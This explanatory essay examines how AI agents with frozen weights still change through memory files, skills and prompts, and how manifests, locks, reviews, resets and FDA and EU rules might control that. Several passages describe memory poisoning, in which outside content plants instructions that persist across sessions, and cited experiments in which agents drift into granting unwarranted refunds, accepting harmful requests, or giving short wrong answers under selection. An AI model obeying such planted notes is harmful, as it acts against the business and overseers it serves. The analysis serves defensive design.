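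Engineers decided what the shop's servers would read from outside, such as a delivery threshold or a database address, but an agent often decides for itself what to store. In Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, people write the files that set the agent's personality and a project's rules, while the agent writes its own notes and a profile of its user. The owner can require approval before the agent saves changes to the notes or profile.

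Programs also wrote some of the servers' external state, including the bot-detection file behind Cloudflare's November 2025 outage. A fixed query produced that file, so it was always a list of features, even when it was wrong, while Hermes can save anything it can put into words.

Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt once, at the start of a session. If it saves a new returns rule on Tuesday, a session open since Monday still has the old notes in its prompt, much as server A kept using Monday's threshold for delivery charges.

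Settings usually have a type and a permitted range, so the shop's program can reject a delivery threshold of −5 or "ask the manager". A memory file can contain any sentence, including "Refund anyone who sounds upset", and the agent may obey it. Skills have the same weakness. A model chooses which skill to load by comparing its description with the task, and Destefanis and colleagues point out that no compiler or type checker verifies the choice. Unclear instructions can produce a wrong result without an error message.

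Attackers can take advantage of this. Xu and colleagues warn that if an agent automatically saves what it reads, a malicious instruction it read once can affect later sessions. Databases have a related weakness, in which text a customer types into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as text in one context.

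It is also hard to tell whether an edit has made a skill safer. Huang and colleagues ran two automatic scanners on 876 edits that developers had made for security reasons. One scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the edits and more after 12.5%. The other found fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. After the rest, each scanner found the same number as before. The scanners may have missed real improvements, but developers who rely on them would have little idea whether their edits had worked.

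Text can also do more for a model than settings can for a server, but its effects are harder to predict. With 20 on/off flags, the shop's image has about a million possible behaviours. Programmers wrote the code for all of them, even if, as at Knight Capital, they later forgot what some of it did. Nobody writes code for what an agent will do after reading a new procedure. The agent's training still limits what it can do, but its range of behaviour is much wider than the image's.

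### Can stored text evolve?

Settings like this rarely spread from one company to another, because a shop's delivery threshold, for example, is no use to a bank. Skill files do spread, and people can copy one, alter it and keep whichever version works better, in a process that resembles natural selection and doesn't require changing the model's weights.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The resemblance can come from copying or imitation, without reproduction. Hendrycks was writing about AI systems in general, but skill files can meet these conditions while the weights stay fixed. They can also pass on what an agent learned while working. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes this inheritance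 of "acquired" traits as a difference between evolving AI and living things.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced this kind of selection. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no memory, and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced the agent with a new one, whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

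In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent that is right with probability $a$ can expect to earn

$$100 - 500(1-a)$$

per round, which is positive only if $a$ is above 0.8. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent made a profit only if it used fewer than 100 tokens. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version without money, in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents per round. These are the averages over ten runs of each version, in the first and last rounds:

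| Version | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that didn't write out their working usually got the answer wrong. No rule rewarded wrong answers, which were a side effect of brevity.

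Accuracy also rose under random replacement. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it could also mean that rewording tends to improve prompts. That would explain part of the rise to 94%, but not the fall to 10%.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to a skill library shared by agents working for eight simulated users. Each night, a model read the records of the day's work and drafted changes to the skills. The system then ran the old and new versions on the same tasks, and every agent got the better one the next day. Over six days, scores in four task categories rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. The system accepted 6 of 19 batches of changes, where a batch is one category's changes from one night.

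Some of the improvement looks like luck. The entire 8-point gain in the safety category and 4.5 of the 11.8 points gained in search appeared after a night when the system had only retested its existing skills, without changing any. The same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, wrote the changes and judged them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes selection as largely "self-referential" when one model both produces and evaluates the candidates.

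Copying is common on GitHub but has less to do with results. Half of the skill files that Destefanis and colleagues collected were exact copies of another file. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) paired skills from a public registry with skills of the same name elsewhere and found that 70.3% of the linked pairs were nearly identical.

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced about 2.2 million cases in which a repository acquired a skill. People usually copied whole catalogues or bundles, so they can rarely have compared the skills one by one. They also preferred sources that others had already copied. In Seddik's model, if one source has twice as many past copies as another and is otherwise similar, people are about three times as likely to copy a bundle from it ($2^{1.64} \approx 3.1$). People may have used some judgement, since skills that Seddik flagged as risky reached fewer repositories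 than expected by chance.

Only 20.9% of copied skills picked up a later edit to their source. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) explains that skills circulate without version numbers or declared dependencies, so their users have no routine way to get a correction. A team with immutable servers can at least replace all of its old machines.

The files on GitHub still meet Hendrycks's conditions, because some spread faster than others. But how fast a file spreads seems to depend more on whether it is in a popular catalogue than on how well it works.

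Hendrycks also predicts that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that people decide which systems to copy and may well choose obedient ones. They compare this to domesticating animals. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. But they are less reassured. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that when agent templates are easy to copy and many people do the selecting, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even with many breeders.

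Skill files currently fit Boudry's description, since people, or programs that people set up, copy them. But the market that charged for tokens is a warning. The researchers controlled the selection completely, and it still produced a tendency to give short wrong answers, which nobody had paid for. That trait is very different from seeking power, so the experiment supports Hendrycks's claims about selection much more than those about selfishness.

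### A frozen model that doesn't adapt

Suppose the shop uses a model to sort customers' emails into returns, deliveries and everything else. It always uses the same version of the model with the same instructions, and the model keeps nothing from one email to the next. In Xu and Wang's notation, the external state never leaves its starting value $\Xi_1$, so for any email $q$ and any time $t$,

$$\pi_t(\tau \mid q) = \pi_{\theta_0}\big(\tau \mid q,\ I(q;\Xi_1)\big) = \pi_1(\tau \mid q).$$

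The system sorts emails by the same policy on the thousandth day as on the first. Its answer to a particular email may still vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and the totals will change if customers start writing about different things. But the system isn't adapting, so the prediction that frozen models will adapt through external state fails here. The first premise of the causal argument fails because a shop may not need to change how it sorts emails for years.

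Every agent in the simulated markets was a system of this sort, with no memory and a fixed prompt. The population's accuracy changed because the researchers kept replacing agents. Similarly, if the shop tries five sets of instructions and keeps the one that sorts best, its sorting improves even though none of the five changed.

### Three different predictions

The claim that frozen models will adapt through external state could mean any of these:

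- **Use:** people will store text outside the weights and give it to models.
- **Material change:** this text will make a substantial difference to what the models do.
- **Replacement:** it will do most of what updates to the weights would otherwise have done.

The millions of skill files already confirm the prediction about use. The experiments on drift and the simulated markets show that material change can happen, though mostly in tests that researchers designed to reveal it. Replacement is a much stronger claim, and the evidence on it is mixed.

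*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) provides the best evidence for keeping lessons outside the model. It tested a robot arm on a reaching task. Letting a model retrieve lessons from past attempts raised its success rate by 34 percentage points. Training a model to imitate an agent that used such lessons raised success by only 1 point over a control, which could easily be chance. Tu concluded that this part of the test was too small to settle whether training works. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison with the opposite result, in which agents did better with their reflections stored in weights than in an external store, especially on new types of question.

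External memory may also turn out to hold new experience only until it is trained into the weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a system that first stores new experience in an external memory. The developers then train the model on selected skills and compare the updated model without the memory to the original model with it. If the updated model passes this test for a skill, the system can delete the records it no longer needs for that skill. The weights would then keep changing, and the external state could shrink.

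Servers also provide little evidence that changing settings can replace releasing new versions. Companies moved many small, frequent changes into settings, but they kept releasing new software. Even at Meta, where developers change app settings far more often than code, Alice could switch on her experimental button only because its code was already on people's phones.

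## What would a freeze have to cover to keep an AI system's behaviour fixed?

A freeze would have to cover every stored input that shapes the system's answers, including the weights, system prompt, memory, tools and documents. A matching hash of the weights file shows only that the weights haven't changed. A company that rents a model over the internet can't check the hash, because it never has the file, so it has to trust the provider's version name.

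### One agent's manifest

A manifest is a list of everything a system reads, with a version for each item. If the online shop runs its customer-service agent on Hermes Agent, the manifest might look like this, with made-up versions:

| Item | Who can write to it | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider | Provider's version name | Fixed |
| Generation settings, such as how randomly the model picks words | Engineers | Release 12 | Fixed |
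| Program that searches documents | Engineers | Release 12 | Fixed |
| List of tools and their descriptions | Engineers | Release 12 | Fixed |
| File locks and approval settings | One operator | Release 12 | Fixed |
| `SOUL.md` (tone) | Staff | Edit 7 | Reviewed |
| `AGENTS.md` (the shop's rules) | Staff | Edit 23 | Reviewed |
| Skills | Staff and the agent | Edit 41 | Reviewed |
| Returns policy and product documents | Policy team | Edition 5 | Reviewed |
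| `MEMORY.md` (lessons from earlier work) | The agent | 1 December, 02:00 | Reviewed |
| Notes on individual customers | The agent | None | Free |
| Orders and stock levels | Customers, staff, other programs | None | Free |

"Fixed" items change only with a new release of the whole agent. A person has to approve each change to a "reviewed" item, and "free" items can change at any time. The shop can hash each of the first ten items (using the version name for the weights) and then hash the list of results:

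$$R = H(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_{10}).$$

$R$ works like the release ID in the twelve-factor rules. If the agent treats two similar customers differently on two days and $R$ is the same on both, engineers can concentrate on the free items, the customers' wording and the randomness in the model's choice of words. They should also check any tool that another company runs, because its behaviour can change while its description stays the same. Freezing the last two rows would make the answers steadier, but the agent couldn't tell customers where today's parcels are.

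A list of hashes can miss a change. According to Nous Research, Hermes loads only one type of project instructions per session, and a file called `.hermes.md` takes priority over `AGENTS.md`. If somebody adds a `.hermes.md`, the agent stops reading the shop's rules, even though `AGENTS.md` still has the right hash. Teams that used CFEngine had the same problem with files that should have been absent. It would be safer to hash the text that Hermes puts into the context as well as the files it might have come from.

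### Locks and reviews

The simplest control is to make instruction files read-only. NemoClaw, which can run Hermes as well as OpenClaw, has a command that locks configuration files against edits from inside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability*, only an operator on the host machine can undo the lock, so a hijacked agent can't unlock the files itself. The operator can record a reason and unlock them for a limited time, such as ten minutes, after which a timer locks them again.

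Locks make maintenance harder. The operator has to unlock the sandbox even to take a snapshot, and unlocking loosens the network rules unless the operator chooses a stricter set. In some set-ups the operator can switch to another model while the sandbox is running, so the first row of the manifest needs checking too.

A memory file can't be read-only if the agent is supposed to learn, but a person can approve what goes into it. In Hermes this option is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, so the agent saves notes without approval, including during unprompted background reviews of its own work. With approval on, those background notes wait in a queue. Hermes refuses an edit if the entry has changed since the agent proposed it, so a reviewer can't accidentally approve a change to different text.

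Free writing has a risk that builds up over time. Xu and colleagues give a simple model in which each piece of outside content has a probability $p$ of planting a malicious note that the agent can later retrieve. If nobody detects or deletes such notes, the probability of at least one after $N$ pieces is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, an agent that has read 10,000 emails and web pages has a 63% chance of holding a malicious note. Review lowers $p$, and so does Hermes's practice of automatically scanning new entries for signs of an attack.

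Reviewing the notes takes somebody's time. If the shop's agent has 500 conversations a day and proposes a note after one in five, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each note needs 50 minutes a day. Reviewers will also approve some harmful notes. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment went wrong after recording that a refund had earned a high rating. That note was accurate, and most reviewers would probably have approved it.

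### Trying a prompt on some customers first

The shop could release a new system prompt in stages, as Cloudflare now does with its settings through Snapstone.

This works well for prompts that fail badly, but small changes in behaviour take a long time to detect. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 2% of refund requests and the new prompt raises this to 3%. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of conversations needed with each prompt is about

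$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.025 \times 0.975}{0.01^2} = 3{,}900,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ is the difference between them. If all 500 daily conversations are refund requests and half of them use the new prompt, the test takes about 16 days. If only 1% use it, the test takes more than a year. Facebook could try a setting for ten minutes because its servers handled so many requests, and most companies with an agent have nothing like that volume.

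### Expiry, resets and old copies

Old notes can expire. Lam and colleagues suggest a formula in which a note's relevance falls with the time $t$ since the agent last retrieved it successfully:

$$w(t) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ sets how long notes last and $\kappa$ the shape of the decline. With $\eta = 30$ days, $\kappa = 1$ and a cut-off of 0.2, a note expires after 48 days without use. The shop's rule about returning Christmas presents would expire by spring, and somebody would have to write it again the following winter. A bad note would never expire if the agent used it every day.

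Hermes limits the size of the memory instead. `MEMORY.md` can hold 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries, which a person can read in a couple of minutes. But when the file is full, the agent has to shorten, merge or delete entries before it can add another. In Lam and colleagues' example, this kind of condensing turned "mild" into "very spicy".

A more drastic method is to apply the phoenix server to agents. Every night, the shop would replace the agent's memory with the last version a person had approved. A bad note would last a day at most, unless the approved version contained it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose as memory grew, which suggests that nightly resets could help, though they didn't test them. The agent would also forget useful things, so a customer who explained a problem on Monday might have to explain it again on Tuesday.

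Restarting the Hermes agent is not enough to reset its behaviour. On messaging services such as Telegram, Hermes treats a chat as one session that continues even after the machine reboots, and starting a new session leaves the memory files unchanged.

If the shop discovers a problem late, it can restore an older memory. NemoClaw keeps snapshots that an operator can name, and can copy one into a separate sandbox, where engineers could test the old memory without disturbing the live agent. NVIDIA's *Create and Restore Snapshots* explains that version numbers are assigned by timestamp, from oldest to newest. Deleting an old snapshot would presumably renumber the later ones, so a manifest should record a snapshot's name or time rather than its version number.

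The restored agent differs slightly from the old one. NemoClaw leaves out the keys that identify the device and merges the old settings with the current configuration, keeping the current values for things like messaging. This avoids the problem the shop would have had with an expired password in an old server image. The agent still loses everything it learned after the snapshot, and restoring its memory doesn't reverse the refunds it has granted.

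### What SSGM would add

Lam and colleagues combine several of these controls in a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM. A separate program sits between the agent and its memory and does three jobs:

1. **It checks what the agent writes.** The program compares each proposed note with a protected set of core facts and rejects the note if both can't be true.
2. **It filters what the agent reads.** A note reaches the context only if it comes from a trusted source, the current user may see it and it is fresh enough.
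3. **It repairs the memory.** The program keeps a log of raw observations that nobody can alter, and regularly corrects the working memory against it.

The third job is supposed to stop errors from building up indefinitely. If each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the program repairs the memory every $N$ updates, the error stays below roughly

$$N\varepsilon + \text{whatever error the repair leaves behind}.$$

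With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a thousand updates without repairs could produce an error of up to 1. Repairs every 50 updates would keep it to about 0.05 plus whatever error the last repair left. But the proof assumes that every repair leaves only a small error, which is the hardest condition to meet when a language model has to interpret the log.

Lam and colleagues haven't tested SSGM, but they suggest an experiment to see whether the error levels off in tasks of more than 100 turns. They also warn that checking every note could slow the agent's replies, and that a strict check may reject correct new information, such as a customer's new address that contradicts the old one.

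A larger gap in the design is that the write check looks only for contradictions. It should catch many false notes, but some of the clearest drift in experiments came from notes that were true or at least contradicted nothing. "The customer gave five stars after a refund" would pass, as would the coding strategies that made Shao and colleagues' agent accept harmful requests. To catch such notes, the shop would have to test how the agent behaves with each note in its context, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their 40 probes.

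### Writing experience into weights instead

Xu and colleagues, who compared an agent's memory to a diary, propose letting the weights change under supervision. The agent would go on using notes for recent, personal or fast-changing information. In the background, a separate process would select experience worth keeping and train it into the model, preferably in small adapters that a team can switch off. They set three conditions:

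- The team can trace every piece of training material to its origin.
- It saves a version of the model before each update, so that it can go back.
- It blocks any update that makes the model less useful, less resistant to attack or worse at what it could already do.

The shop would add an adapter to the manifest as another reviewed item. It might update the adapter once a month after a full set of tests, much as it releases a server image. This has an advantage over thousands of small edits to notes, because the team tests one new version before anybody uses it.

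Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned experience could get into the weights too, where it may be harder to find and remove than a bad database entry and could affect more users. They call their conditions "requirements, not guarantees", and nobody has yet shown that the whole process works reliably on the largest models. They would keep relying on notes until an update passes its checks.

### Would a ban on weight updates hide the changes?

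Freezing only the weights could let changes in behaviour go unnoticed if people treated the weights as the whole system. A shop's new policies, for example, would go into prompts, skills and notes, and an inspector who checked only the weights would miss them.

Text is much easier to inspect than weights. Anyone can open `MEMORY.md`, search it for "refund", compare it with last week's version and delete a line, which nobody can do with billions of numbers. This is a good reason to prefer notes for rules that change often.

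But there may be more files than anyone has time to read. If the shop kept a profile on each of 10,000 customers, and each was 1,375 characters long, the limit Hermes sets for its user file, the profiles would contain about 2.3 million words and take roughly 150 hours to read once. Some external state, such as the scores that decide which notes an agent retrieves, isn't readable text. And as the experiments on drift showed, a person can understand a note perfectly and still not foresee what the agent will do with it.

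A ban on weight updates therefore makes change easier to inspect only if the rule also requires someone to record and test the text. Existing regulations give some idea of how such a rule might work.

### What the FDA counts as a change

For most AI medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the manufacturer to get a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts: a list of the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and an assessment of benefits and risks. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

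The plan should specify whether software or people will make the changes, whether every device will change in the same way, and how often changes will occur. The FDA describes a device that changes once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'", while another might adapt continuously during use. The FDA's current version (2025) has the same title, and a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same distinctions.

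An edited prompt could easily count as a change, because the basic test is how the edit affects the device, not where it is stored. If a manufacturer edited a symptom checker's prompt so that it stopped sending people with chest pain to hospital, the edit would surely need authorisation, even if the weights stayed the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would normally need only a record.

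A growing memory is harder to classify. Saving a patient's allergy might be ordinary use of the authorised device, like storing a blood pressure reading. But saving lessons that alter the device's advice to later patients looks more like the automatic changes described in the guidance, for which the FDA suggests "boundaries or guardrails". The FDA also wants planned changes to be few, specific and testable. A memory that can hold any sentence fits those criteria poorly. A manufacturer would have a better chance of meeting them with a memory limited to a few fields, such as language and allergies, whose permitted values it could test.

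Many small changes can add up to a large one, and the guidance partly addresses this. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an official explained that the risk assessment should cover the combined effect of the changes as well as each change separately. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its product with an existing device must also use the version of that device from before any changes under the device's plan. The standard therefore doesn't move with every update, although the FDA can later clear an updated version as a new standard.

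This guidance was written mainly with retraining in mind, and the FDA is now considering generative AI separately. Its August 2026 discussion paper covers changes from manufacturers' updates, "ongoing model evolution" and outside companies' updates to the underlying model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). "Ongoing model evolution" could include a growing memory or refer only to weights. The options for handling such changes range from keeping internal records to requiring authorisation first. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the discussion paper proposes no change in policy.

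There are few examples to learn from. As of 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Even among makers of other AI devices, most don't use predetermined change control plans, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

### What the EU counts as a change

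The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must first put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" means a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that meets both of these conditions:

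- The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
- It affects whether the system meets the requirements, or it alters the intended purpose.

The definition refers to a change to an AI system, and a system includes more than its model. Suppose a company edits the prompt of a recruitment agent. Asking for shorter summaries would probably make no legal difference. Telling the agent to prefer applicants who live nearby could make it less accurate or introduce bias, so this might well be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it. Using the agent to choose which employees to dismiss would change its purpose, even if the weights stayed the same.

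Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The rules will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, so there are no decisions under them yet on prompts or memory.

Article 43(4) of the 2024 text makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory could plausibly qualify as a system that continues to learn. But a provider who wrote only that the agent "will learn from its users" would have determined little in advance. The case would be stronger if the provider had listed the kinds of notes the agent could save and tested how far those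 notes could shift its ranking of applicants.
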